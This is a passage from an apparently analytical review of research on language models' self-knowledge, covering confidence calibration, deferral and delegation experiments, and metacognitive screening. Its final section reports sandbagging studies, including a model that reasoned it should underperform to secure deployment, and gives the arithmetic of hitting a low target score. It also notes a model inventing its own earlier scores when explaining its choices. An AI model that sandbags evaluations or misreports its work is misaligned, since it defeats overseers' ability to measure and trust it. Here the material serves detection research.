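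Five of the ten models came from OpenAI and five from Anthropic. Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. The final estimate separated successes from failures significantly better than the one after the first tool call for only four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 with reasoning off, and o1). The other six may have improved by too little for the test to detect. With 499 tasks split evenly between success and failure, the 95 per cent margin of error on an AUROC of 0.65 is about 0.05.

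All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and their AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve, which widened the gap in confidence between successes and failures. Their confidence on the tasks they would fail rose more slowly but eventually caught up. Several of these models recovered some discrimination when they reflected on the submitted solution. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten at the tasks, became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned before replying did no better than the others on either measure, and sometimes did worse.

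*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) reports a similar test on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Before each attempt, one agent estimated whether another agent built on the same model would succeed. The estimating agent could read the code but not change or run it. After the attempt, a reviewing agent saw the proposed solution and gave a new estimate.

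| Model | True success rate | Predicted before | Predicted after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

An AUROC of 0.64 is what two bell curves half a standard deviation apart would produce, so even the best estimates here overlap heavily between successes and failures. The margins of error are wide (0.49 to 0.78 for that figure), and none of the three differences between before and after is significant on its own, though all point the same way. Seeing the finished work did not help, which fits the finding that most of Barkan and colleagues' models did not improve significantly by the end.

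The two studies differ on how confidence changes during an attempt. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, confidence fell. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate dropped from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through to 17 per cent at three-quarters, which was below its true success rate. The drop was about the same size whether the attempt eventually succeeded or failed, so it was mostly a change in bias. The prompts may explain part of the difference from the Sonnet results, because Kaddour and colleagues asked for an evaluation of the work so far and suggested looking for signs of confusion.

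Telling the reviewing agent to search for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates dropped by 11 points on working solutions and 12 points on broken ones, which is almost a pure shift in bias. The other two models' estimates dropped more on broken solutions, as they would if the search had uncovered real evidence, but these differences could be due to chance.

A statistical correction improved GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration more than the bug hunt did. It cut the ordinary reviews' calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01 but kept their estimates in the same order, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58. Like Model A's in the opening example, the corrected estimates are nearly perfectly calibrated but of little help in choosing which solutions to check.

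### A bias that stays put

The most recent comparison, from October 2026, covers command-line tasks. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to estimate their probability of success from the task description alone, then ran up to 32 attempts at each task. One of the models, GLM-5.2, is a large open model, and the other two are small enough to run on a consumer device. The predicted rates below are the true success rates plus the published overconfidence.

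| Model | TBLite: true | TBLite: predicted | Terminal-Bench 2.1: true | Terminal-Bench 2.1: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

On the harder test, Terminal-Bench 2.1, each model lowered its predictions by almost as much as its success rate fell, so its overconfidence grew by only 2 or 3 points. This is consistent with a stable bias, and someone who had measured that bias on TBLite could have corrected the average prediction on the harder test to within about 3 points. Both tests contain similar tasks, so the result doesn't show that a correction learned on ordinary programming would hold for very different tasks.

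Even after such a correction, the estimates would have predicted success on individual tasks poorly. Suvarna and colleagues report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 scored 0.21, Tmax-9B 0.30 and Qwen3.5-9B 0.40. Subtracting each model's average error from its estimates would lower these scores to about 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26. Using each model's overall success rate as the estimate for every task would give 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24. Either the models ranked the tasks badly or their estimates varied too widely. An AUROC would help to show which, but Suvarna and colleagues did not calculate one.

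GLM-5.2 is also some way behind the strongest systems, which in October 2026 succeeded on 87.4 per cent of Terminal-Bench 2.1. A system with that success rate can overestimate it by at most 12.6 points. Overconfidence on this benchmark will therefore shrink as models improve, regardless of their self-knowledge, and researchers will need harder tasks to measure it.

### Rating difficulty and whole kinds of task

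Two studies from 2025 used tasks other than programming. In one, *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) gave models four multiple-choice questions at a time, together with their answers, and asked them to rank the questions by how difficult they would find them. The larger models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered about 70 per cent of pairs correctly and the smaller ones about 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Reasoning made almost no difference on average (68.3 per cent with it and 68.7 without).

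To calculate these figures, Ezra and colleagues counted a question as harder if the model got it wrong, and ranked questions with the same result by the length of the model's answer. The reasoning models answered 88 per cent of the questions correctly, so both questions would have the same result in roughly four pairs out of five. The score therefore mostly reflects how well a model predicts the length of its answers, rather than whether it will succeed.

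In another part of the benchmark, which is more relevant to dangerous abilities, models predicted whether they would answer a request and then received the request. Some were requests that models are supposed to refuse. Nearly all models erred mostly by predicting that they would refuse and then answering. A model's statement that it will not help with something therefore does not prove that it won't, or show whether it could.

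The broadest kind of self-report, about a whole type of task, gets its most direct test from Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*. They collected 31 tables of data, each with a yes-or-no outcome to predict, such as whether a patient has diabetes or a flight will be late. Four models from 2023 and 2024 made the predictions one row at a time. The researchers scored each task by the probability that a row with a "yes" outcome received a higher prediction than a row with a "no". (This is the AUROC formula applied to the type 1 task, so it measures skill and not self-knowledge.)

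Before attempting a task, each model read a description of it and predicted how well it would do, giving one rating from 1 to 5, another from 0 to 1, and a direct forecast of its score. Across the 31 tasks, these predictions were somewhat related to actual performance for GPT-4o, but essentially unrelated for GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

The models' behaviour was a much better guide. Ren and colleagues measured how widely a model's predictions varied from row to row, which can be done without knowing the correct answers. This spread accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in performance between tasks for GPT-4o and 27 per cent for Llama. A model that gives almost every patient the same risk probably can't tell them apart. A tester who wants to know whether a model can do a kind of task may therefore learn more from letting it try some unlabelled examples than from asking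 it.

Ren and colleagues also found a reason to distrust any self-report about a subject area. They had the models predict other columns of the same tables, which brought the total to 316 tasks. For GPT-4o-mini, 19 per cent of the variation in performance lay between tables and 81 per cent lay between tasks on the same table, so "I am good at predicting medical outcomes" would be a poor summary of such a model's ability. Much of the variation within tables arose because some columns are hard for any method to predict. When the researchers divided each score by that of a conventional program trained on the data, the share between tables rose to 53 per cent.

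### Whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider does

Results on BigCodeBench show roughly how well a model could predict its own success just by recognising which tasks are easy or hard for every model. While preparing another experiment, Barkan and colleagues found 271 tasks that all their models had solved and 193 that all had failed, together 41 per cent of the benchmark. For a model that solves half of the tasks, a predictor that recognised both groups and guessed on the rest would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. Nobody could recognise both groups perfectly from the task text, but the calculation shows how much sensitivity is possible without knowing anything about the particular model. A fairer test of self-knowledge would use only the other 676 tasks, on which the models differ.

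One task from Suvarna and colleagues, involving a server that checks users' access tokens, illustrates how a model can lack self-knowledge. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated their chance of completing it at 88 per cent. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. The estimate was reasonable for a strong model, but not for Qwen3.5-9B.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models know things about themselves that an outsider does not. The researchers trained a model to predict features of its own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as whether it would choose a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model to predict the first model's replies, using records of the first model's behaviour. In experiments with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models, the first model predicted itself better than the second did, even when the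 second was more capable in general. When the researchers deliberately changed the first model's behaviour with further training, its predictions changed accordingly.

This is evidence of an inside advantage, but it doesn't extend to capability self-reports. The advantage appeared on simple tasks and disappeared on more complex ones. A model may also predict a short reply by working it out internally and then reporting the feature it was asked about. If so, the experiment has the same weakness as a one-step coding test with hidden reasoning, and working out the reply internally wouldn't help with a task that takes 70 tool calls.

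Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They asked 21 open models questions about grammar and word prediction, and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to the text itself. If a model had special access to its own knowledge, its replies should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model. They found no evidence of this. The two studies are compatible because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict their own behavior, while Song and colleagues tested models without such training. Models may lack special access by default but be able to gain it through training.

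The default matters most when a tester just asks a model what it can do. Other evidence, including Moran and Whiting's comparison of 20 models, agrees with Song and colleagues. In Ren and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini's scores on the 31 tasks tracked Llama's more closely than they tracked the conventional program's, so the two language models shared strengths and weaknesses that the difficulty of the data does not explain. A record of how similar models have performed may therefore predict a model's success as well as the model's own report does.

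A model may hold more information about its chances of success than it reports. In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado and colleagues (2025) recorded the internal activity of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters after they read a question but before they began to answer. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activity values, to predict whether the answer would be right. Probes trained on trivia also worked on other kinds of factual questions. The probes outperformed both the models' stated in-advance confidence and predictors that had no access to the models' internals.

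That result suggests that outsiders can predict a model's success better by looking inside it than by only asking it questions. However, the probes did much worse on questions that required mathematical reasoning. A model may have an immediate internal signal of whether it can recall a fact, but its success at a long calculation depends on steps it has not yet taken. Dangerous tasks such as breaking into a network are more like long calculations than factual recall, because success at them also depends on later steps.

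## Experiments in which models choose whether to answer, decline or hand over

In a choice experiment, the model decides whether to take on a task, and the researcher compares its choices with its results. A model that estimates its chance of success well can still choose badly if it sets the wrong threshold for taking on a task.

### When to accept a task

Suppose a task pays a reward r for success and costs c for failure, and declining it pays nothing. If p is the model's chance of success, its expected profit from accepting is

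p r − (1 − p) c

This is greater than zero when p (r + c) is greater than c, so the model should accept when

p > c / (r + c)

The threshold is 50 per cent when a failure loses as much as a success gains, and 75 per cent when it loses three times as much.

Over many tasks, the profit depends on how well the model's acceptances separate the tasks it can do from the ones it can't. Let f be the share of tasks on offer that the model can solve. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of those solvable tasks that it accepts, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of the unsolvable tasks that it accepts. Then, for each task offered,

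expected profit = r f TPR − c (1 − f) FPR

As with confidence ratings, the model's sensitivity determines the shape of the ROC curve, and its threshold determines where its TPR and FPR fall on that curve.

### When to hand a task over

Now suppose that someone else could do the task, with a chance of success q, and that handing it over costs an extra h, such as the price of an expert's time. Doing the task itself earns the model p (r + c) − c on average, and handing it over earns q (r + c) − c − h. The model should keep the task when

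p > q − h / (r + c)

provided that this also beats declining. For example, let r be 1 and c be 3, and let an expert succeed 95 per cent of the time at an extra cost of 0.4. The model should then keep only tasks on which its own chance exceeds 85 per cent. At 80 per cent it would still make a profit alone (0.2 on average), but the expert would make more (0.4).

In practice, q varies from task to task and is often lower on tasks where p is lower. A model that hands over tasks that look hard gains little if its teammate also does poorly on the same tasks.

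DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, study the special case in which the human is right by definition. An error carries a loss of c_w, using the human's time carries a loss of c_l, and a correct automatic decision carries no loss. Setting q to 1 and r to 0 in the rule above gives their threshold, 1 − c_l / c_w. They also prove that any constant bias in the model's estimates raises the expected loss.

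The added cost grows faster than the bias. If an error costs four times as much as the human's time, the threshold for answering is 75 per cent. If the model's true chances of success are also spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, accurate estimates give an average cost per task of 0.875 times the cost of the human's time. This rises to 0.955 if the model overestimates its chances by 20 points, and to 1.195 if it overestimates them by 40, which is worse than handing over every task.

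### How much of a loss is bias

In their 2025 essay, Barkan and colleagues applied the acceptance rule to models' estimates for BigCodeBench programming tasks. The researchers set the thresholds and the models made no choices, so the result doesn't reflect the models' skill at making decisions. The researchers also set r and c to 1 and weighted the tasks so that the ones each model could solve counted for half the total, which reduces expected profit to half the difference between TPR and FPR.

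| How GPT-4.1's contracts are chosen | TPR − FPR | Profit per contract |
|---|---|---|
| Its estimates at face value, threshold 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Its estimates with the threshold reset to 0.97 | about 0.2 | about 0.1 |
| Perfect self-knowledge | 1 | 0.5 |

Taken at face value, GPT-4.1's estimates led it to accept every contract and fail on half. Resetting the threshold corrects for overconfidence without adding any information, so the 0.1 it recovers is the cost of bias. The other 0.4 is the cost of poor sensitivity, because no threshold can recover it. (The 0.1 is slightly flattering, since Barkan and colleagues picked the threshold using the same results that they scored it on.)

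If the estimates for solvable and unsolvable tasks followed bell curves of equal width, a profit of 0.1 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.64. A profit of 0.4 would require an AUROC of about 0.965, far above what any model has achieved when predicting its success on programming tasks.

Bias accounts for only a fifth of the loss here because the stakes are equal. If a failure lost 9 points instead of 1, a model that accepted everything would lose an average of 4 points per contract. Declining everything would raise its average to 0, so bias would account for at least 4 of the 4.5 points between it and a model with perfect self-knowledge.

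The share of solvable tasks matters too. When it was very low or very high, the models did no better than chance, even with the threshold reset. This follows from the profit formula. With equal stakes and only one task in ten solvable, a model makes money only if it accepts solvable tasks at more than nine times the rate of unsolvable ones. If no threshold achieves that, the model does best by declining everything.

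### Learning from nine contracts

In the second experiment of their later paper, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 for working code and costing $1 for a failure. The model estimated its chance of success on each contract, then accepted or declined it. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result. It could see everything from the earlier contracts when making each new decision. There were 512 sequences, one for every possible pattern of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, the same as declining them all.

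GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, and its profit rose. Its AUROC did not improve, and its average estimate of success fell only a little. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, but their AUROC improved slightly at most. Every model remained overconfident, even after repeated failures.

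Accepting fewer contracts cannot raise profit on its own in this set-up, because a model that declined at random would still average zero. The Sonnet models must have had some sensitivity from the start, but it could not help while they accepted nearly everything. Early failures led them to adopt a stricter threshold, which allowed their sensitivity to raise profit.

Two features of the design limit what this shows about self-knowledge. The contracts used only tasks that either all the original models had solved or all had failed, so a model could do well by recognising what is hard for language models in general. The prompt also told the models that a failure on an accepted contract meant they had been overconfident and should be "more judicious in the future". A model that followed this instruction would accept fewer contracts after failing, even if it had learned nothing about its abilities.

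Barkan and colleagues then checked whether the decisions made sense given the models' own estimates. They grouped the contracts by how much money the model had at the time and found the confidence threshold that best predicted its decisions in each group. These thresholds predicted nearly all the decisions. The researchers used them to work out how much each model valued each extra dollar, and concluded that all the models were risk-averse but approximately rational.

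Agreement between a model's estimates and its decisions is weaker evidence of honest reporting than it seems. The model wrote its estimate just before its decision, on the same line, so it could have based the decision on that number. A model that accepts 95 per cent of contracts is also easy to predict, because a threshold set below all its estimates predicts that it will accept every contract, which is right 95 per cent of the time.

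### Whether models adjust to the stakes

A rational decision-maker should also move its threshold when the stakes change. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 10, for example, a model should answer only when it is at least 91 per cent sure. Barkan and colleagues kept the stakes fixed. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raises the penalty for wrong answers on three question sets, from school mathematics to expert-level science. The models still answered almost everything, even when the penalty was high enough that they should have passed on most questions. So a model may keep to a consistent threshold at one level of risk and fail to move it at another. In two-choice tasks, however, GPT-5 did move its criterion a long way when a prompt warned of risk.

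DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured models' threshold for handing over a decision when nobody mentions costs. Eight models predicted human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest kept a hotel booking, then chose whether to act on the prediction or hand the decision to a person. Each case included a hint stating how accurate a simple prediction rule was for cases of that type. This let the researchers find the stated accuracy at which each model handed over half of its cases.

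That point was 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 91 per cent for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100 per cent, meaning that by the fitted trend they would hand over most cases even when certain to be right. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. Replacing one model with another in an automated system could therefore change how often the system hands over cases, even if both models are equally accurate.

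The researchers also tried to move the threshold to 75 per cent by telling two of the models that an error is four times as bad as handing over. The table shows how often each model then chose the option with the lower expected loss.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, least reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
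| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training worked even better. After training on worked examples of the cost calculation, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice almost every time, including on film recommendations, which were not in its training. But when the researchers removed the hint about accuracy, it invented accuracy figures and its score fell to about 84 per cent. It had learned to apply the rule to a probability that someone else supplied, but not to estimate the probability itself, which is the harder part of deferral.

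Prompt wording alone can also move the threshold. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), GPT-4o passed on 72 per cent of a set of difficult factual questions when the prompt urged caution and on 35 per cent when it did not. Under both prompts, and in all eight test conditions, models passed more often on questions they would have got wrong than on those they would have got right, so some sensitivity remained.

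### The Delegate Game

Choosing between answering and handing over to a teammate is a harder test, because the model has to judge the teammate's ability as well as its own. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) uses a game to test this. The model first sees 50 questions and which ones its teammate got right. It then answers or delegates each new question, with the goal of getting as many right as possible as a team. There is no penalty for delegating or for wrong answers, so by the rule above the model should answer whenever it is more likely than its teammate to be right.

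Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions without a teammate. A model that can judge its own ability should answer the questions it got right in that test and delegate the others, but it could also do this by responding to signs that a question is hard. Ackerman therefore used partial correlations, which measure the link between two things after removing what other factors explain. The controls included topic, answer type, question length, the share of non-letter characters and, for the science questions, human difficulty ratings. For some models, they also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

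Across 17 model settings and four question sets, the highest partial correlation between getting a question right and choosing to answer it was 0.3. Many of the correlations were significant, and newer models generally did better, but few models showed the effect on all four sets. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may score higher.

Correctness is a noisy measure of a model's confidence, since a confident model can be wrong. When Ackerman instead used how widely the model had spread its token probabilities over the possible answers, the best partial correlation was nearly 0.5. This suggests that the models acted on some internal signal of doubt that was only partly accurate.

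Bias also lowers these correlations. Suppose a model gets half of the questions wrong but delegates only a tenth of all questions, all of which it would have got wrong. Its choices contain no false alarms, yet their correlation with correctness is only 0.33. This example contradicts *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, Ackerman's interim report, which treats a correlation of this kind as a measure of insight that a badly placed threshold does not affect.

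Many of the models had badly placed thresholds. Some delegated far too few questions even when the teammate had a perfect record and delegating every question would have been best. OpenAI's models leaned significantly towards answering in 15 of 16 tests. However, the interim report found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much. Misjudging the teammate is probably not the cause, because the pattern was broadly the same when the models had no teammate and could only answer or pass.

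Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's score above what the better of the two players would have achieved alone, and it did so on two question sets, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points. In most other cases, sending every question to the better player would have produced a substantially higher score than the team achieved.

The models' explanations of their choices were poor evidence of how they made those choices. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes invented its score from the first phase. It delegated in one reply, where it gave the score as 11 out of 50, and answered in another, where it gave 32 out of 50.

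Ackerman also compared the game with asking models how confident they were. Stated confidence followed surface signs of difficulty more closely than delegation choices did, and in most cases it followed the models' token probabilities less closely. This agrees with Ren and colleagues' finding that models' behaviour was a better guide than their self-ratings.

A second game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. In the Second Chance Game, the model sees a question from the earlier test, is told that its answer was wrong without being shown that answer, and has to give a different one. Several models changed their answers more often than they did with a neutral prompt stating that the answer had been lost, but at best about half as much as they should have. GPT-4o did well at this game, and GPT-5 did not stand out in the Delegate Game, so knowing what one would answer and knowing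 whether to answer may be separate skills.

### Keeping, withdrawing and betting

Models can also make the choice after they answer. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 models 524 items from six areas, including learning, attention and social reasoning. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was right. The main measure is the withdrawal rate on wrong answers minus the withdrawal rate on right ones.

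Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average gap, at 39 percentage points, followed by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at 32. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 97 per cent of its answers and had a gap of −1. The correlation between the ranking by gap and the ranking by accuracy is 0.16, so the two are closer to unrelated, although Cacioli describes one as roughly the reverse of the other. The gap also depends on how readily a model withdraws answers in general, a weakness that Fleming and Lau identified in simple comparisons of two rates.

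On six trick questions about made-up words, 17 of the 20 models got every one wrong, yet kept and bet on all their answers.

In the sixth area, the models had to choose in advance whether to answer directly, take a hint or decline. A correct direct answer earned full credit, a correct answer with a hint earned half, and declining earned a quarter. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered directly 98.6 per cent of the time. Cacioli concludes that they monitor their answers without regulating their behaviour, but the payoffs may explain the result more simply. Since the other options earn at most half credit, a model should answer directly whenever its chance of being right is above 50 per cent. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.91 on these items, so answering nearly all of them directly was probably the right policy.

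### Screening out uninformative choices

A follow-up, *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026), adapts a check from personality testing. Psychologists check whether someone has answered a questionnaire meaningfully before they interpret the scores, since a person who ticks "yes" to everything has revealed nothing. Cacioli's version rejects a model if it keeps at least 95 per cent of its wrong answers, withdraws at least half of its right answers, withdraws at least half of the answers that most other models keep, or withdraws right answers more often than wrong ones.

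Four of the 20 models failed: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 80B Think and the very small Gemma 1B. For the last three, the correlation between keeping an answer and being right was between −0.03 and 0.05. The other 16 models averaged 0.18, which is still weak.

A model can pass the screen even if its choices are uninformative. Cacioli tested the screen on simulated models, and one that kept a random 80 per cent of its answers passed. Two of the 16 real models that passed had no significant correlation between keeping an answer and getting it right.

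Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, adapts the screen to stated confidence:

1. Count ratings of 50 per cent or more as high and the rest as low.
2. Reject the ratings if they take fewer than three different values, or if more than 95 per cent of them fall on one side.
3. Give no verdict if any combination of high or low and right or wrong has fewer than five answers.
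4. Reject the ratings if at least half of the right answers have low confidence.
5. Reject them if at least 95 per cent of the wrong answers have high confidence.
6. Reject them if low confidence is clearly more common on right answers than on wrong ones.

Steps 4 to 6 also take the margin of error into account, so that a borderline result counts as uncertain.

All seven small models tested on trivia questions failed. On average, 92 per cent of their confidence ratings were 95 or higher, and two models never gave a rating below 50. Ratings like these are useless for most decisions. But AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.68, because the models gave their few lower ratings more often to wrong answers.

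The cut at 50 makes the screen too strict for some purposes. It would reject Model B from the opening example at step 2, because that model's ratings identify every error but never fall below 60. Checking AUROC and how many different ratings a model regularly uses would reject the same useless models without rejecting a good one.

### How DeepSeek-R1 came to look inverted

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, gave the strangest result in the battery, withdrawing 94.6 per cent of its right answers but only about 8 per cent of its wrong ones. The correlation between keeping an answer and being right was −0.798. Taken literally, this means R1 could tell which answers were right and withdrew those. Cacioli suggests that long reasoning had made it cautious on principle. It may also have misinterpreted the instruction.

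The published percentages are precise enough to recover the number of answers behind them:

| | Kept | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Marked right | 24 | 423 |
| Marked wrong | 71 | 6 |

These counts reproduce the correlation of −0.798 exactly, but they also suggest a more mundane explanation. The analysis apparently marked each question that R1 declined as an error and treated "keep" as confidence in a wrong answer, although R1 had given no answer. In each of the five areas where R1 had to answer every question, it withdrew at least 91 per cent of its answers, and in four of them it made no errors. At most eight of the 71 wrong answers recorded as kept can therefore come from those five areas. The rest must come from the sixth, where R1 declined 71 of the 72 questions.

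Without those items, R1 withdrew nearly all of its answers, whether right or wrong. Its choices were uninformative, so the screen correctly rejected them, but there is no good evidence that they were inverted.

A misread instruction probably does not explain why R1 withdrew so many answers. If R1 had taken "withdraw" to mean something like "hand in", it would have withdrawn its right answers and also bet on them. Cacioli writes that R1 bet on every response, which would fit. However, R1 withdrew 94.6 per cent of its right answers and both withdrew and bet on only 37.1 per cent, so more than half were withdrawn with no recorded bet. The published table of these choices has no refusals to bet for R1 or Claude Haiku 4.5, and it covers only 248 of R1's 524 responses and 355 of Haiku's, probably because the count left out refusals to bet. If so, R1 turned down most bets on its right answers, which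 misreading "withdraw" would not explain.

R1's refusal to attempt 71 of 72 questions also suggests general caution, because the options there had different names. DeepSeek-V3.2, a related model without the long reasoning, withdrew only 8.6 per cent of its right answers under the same wording, so the instruction was not confusing in itself. Renaming the options "submit" and "discard" would be an easy way to settle whether the names affected R1's choices.

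### Whether the choices are only trained habits

A sceptic could argue that the models produced all of these results without consulting any estimate of their own success. Companies train chatbots to decline some questions, and a model could have learned to pass on obscure dates and unfamiliar names. Cacioli replies that the origin of a choice doesn't matter as long as the choice carries information about whether the answer is right. As with confidence copied from human writing, this defence is weaker for unfamiliar kinds of question.

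If the habit explanation is right, choices should depend on how a question looks rather than on the model's confidence on that occasion. Ackerman's results partly support this. Surface features often predicted delegation as well as the models' own uncertainty did, and nearly 30 per cent of the features that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on them. But uncertainty still predicted delegation after Ackerman controlled for those features. It also predicted delegation, though less strongly, when models had to choose before they could produce any answer.

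Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested more directly whether models use their confidence to decide when to answer. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, recorded the probability it assigned to its answer, and then asked the same questions with an option to pass. This probability predicted passing about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, the ease of finding relevant information, or the question's wording and topic did. GPT-4o was as likely to pass as to answer when its confidence was about 77 per cent.

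The researchers then experimented on another model, Gemma 3 27B. They found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished confident answers from doubtful ones, and added or subtracted it while the model worked. The model passed on 66.5 per cent of questions with the strongest push towards doubt and 7.0 per cent with the strongest push towards confidence. The wording of the questions stayed the same, so wording alone cannot explain the change.

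To find the pattern used in this intervention, Kumaran and colleagues compared cases by how much more probability the model gave to its best answer than to passing. The pattern may therefore contain a plain tendency to pass as well as confidence in the answer, and adding that tendency would produce more passes. They attribute 67 per cent of the effect to shifts in confidence, but they count a fall in the probability of passing as part of such a shift, so their analysis cannot separate confidence from the tendency to pass.

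GPT-4o's choices also left much of the available information unused. It chose not to answer 57 per cent of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69 per cent, compared with 64 per cent on the full set. Its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90. If it had answered the same number of questions but picked those with the highest probabilities, its accuracy would have been around 94 per cent, assuming bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers. The choices therefore reflect more than a habit tied to wording, but a system that used the probabilities directly could defer far better than the model did.

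### How people use a model's confidence

In most everyday uses, a person ultimately decides whether to rely on a model. Steyvers and Peters report in a review that people rely heavily on verbal signs of doubt, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure", which models seldom use. One likely cause is that companies train chatbots to give replies that people like, and people tend to rate replies lower when they express doubt. A reader who sees no such signs may trust an answer even more than the model's own overconfident estimate would justify.

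People also respond to features unrelated to accuracy, such as the length of the answer. Non-experts have the most reason to ask a model, but Steyvers and Peters expect them to be especially vulnerable to this, because people who know little about a subject are worse at judging how much others know about it.

If a person first reads a confident, detailed and wrong answer from the model, their chance of getting the task right may fall on exactly the tasks where the model's errors most need correcting. The rule for handing over leaves this out, because it treats the person's chance of success as independent of the model. Handing over a decision together with the model's draft answer may therefore bring a smaller gain than the formula predicts. Withholding the draft until the person has formed a view would avoid this, but it would take more of the person's time, which raises h.

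## Tests on models that underperform on purpose

Researchers who study confidence normally assume that a model's answers are its best effort. That assumption fails when a model sandbags, or underperforms on purpose. In 2024, Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that a single instruction can make a model sandbag. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they told a model to answer incorrectly whenever the right answer might provide dangerous information, and it then failed questions that it readily answered under a control prompt. *Lessons from a Chimp* also describes an experiment in which a model had the goal of advancing mathematics but was told that scoring above 50 per cent would rule out its deployment. Its score dropped, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

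Testers can't count on a model to write down its plan to underperform, but self-knowledge offers two other clues. A model aiming for a specific low score has to estimate how many tasks it would otherwise solve, so an overconfident model should miss its target. A model that gets nearly every multiple-choice question wrong must have some information about the right answers, so a score well below chance reveals hidden knowledge.

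### Aiming low and landing lower

An overconfident model that aims for a low score makes a real attempt at too few tasks. If it solves 40 per cent of a test but expects to solve 80 per cent, and it aims for 30 per cent, it will score 0.3/0.8 × 40, or 15 per cent. In general, if it picks the tasks to fail at random, then

actual score = target × true success rate / expected success rate

Barkan and colleagues simulated this in their 2025 essay for 15 models, using the models' estimates for BigCodeBench tasks. None of the models actually sandbagged. The researchers calculated what each would have scored if it had acted on its own estimates. Let pᵢ be the model's estimated chance of solving task i, qᵢ the probability that it fails the task on purpose, and N the number of tasks. The score it expects is then

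expected score = (1/N) Σ (1 − qᵢ) pᵢ

and it chooses the values of qᵢ so that this equals the target, T. A model that sees one task at a time can do this by setting qᵢ to 1 − T/pᵢ. A model that knows the whole test in advance can instead attempt the tasks it is most confident about and fail the others.

Sensitivity helps a model hit its target score only if the model can see the whole test. Suppose the model in the example gives half of the tasks a 90 per cent chance of success and solves 60 per cent of them, and gives the other half a 70 per cent chance and solves 20 per cent. If it sees the whole test, it attempts a third of all the tasks, all from the easier half, and scores 20 per cent. If it sees one task at a time, it scores about 14 per cent. Better sensitivity would bring the 20 per cent score closer to the target of 30, but a model can reliably hit its target only if it is well calibrated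 on the tasks it attempts.

In the main simulation, the target was GPT-4.1's score, as if a regulation restricted any model that scored higher. An alarm went off if a model scored below Llama Scout, the weakest of the 15. Every model scored far below the target and set off the alarm, whichever strategy it used. Claude Opus 4 scored well below GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model. When each model aimed for 70 per cent of its own true score instead, the newer Claude models came closer to their targets than the older ones did, while the GPT and Llama families showed no trend.

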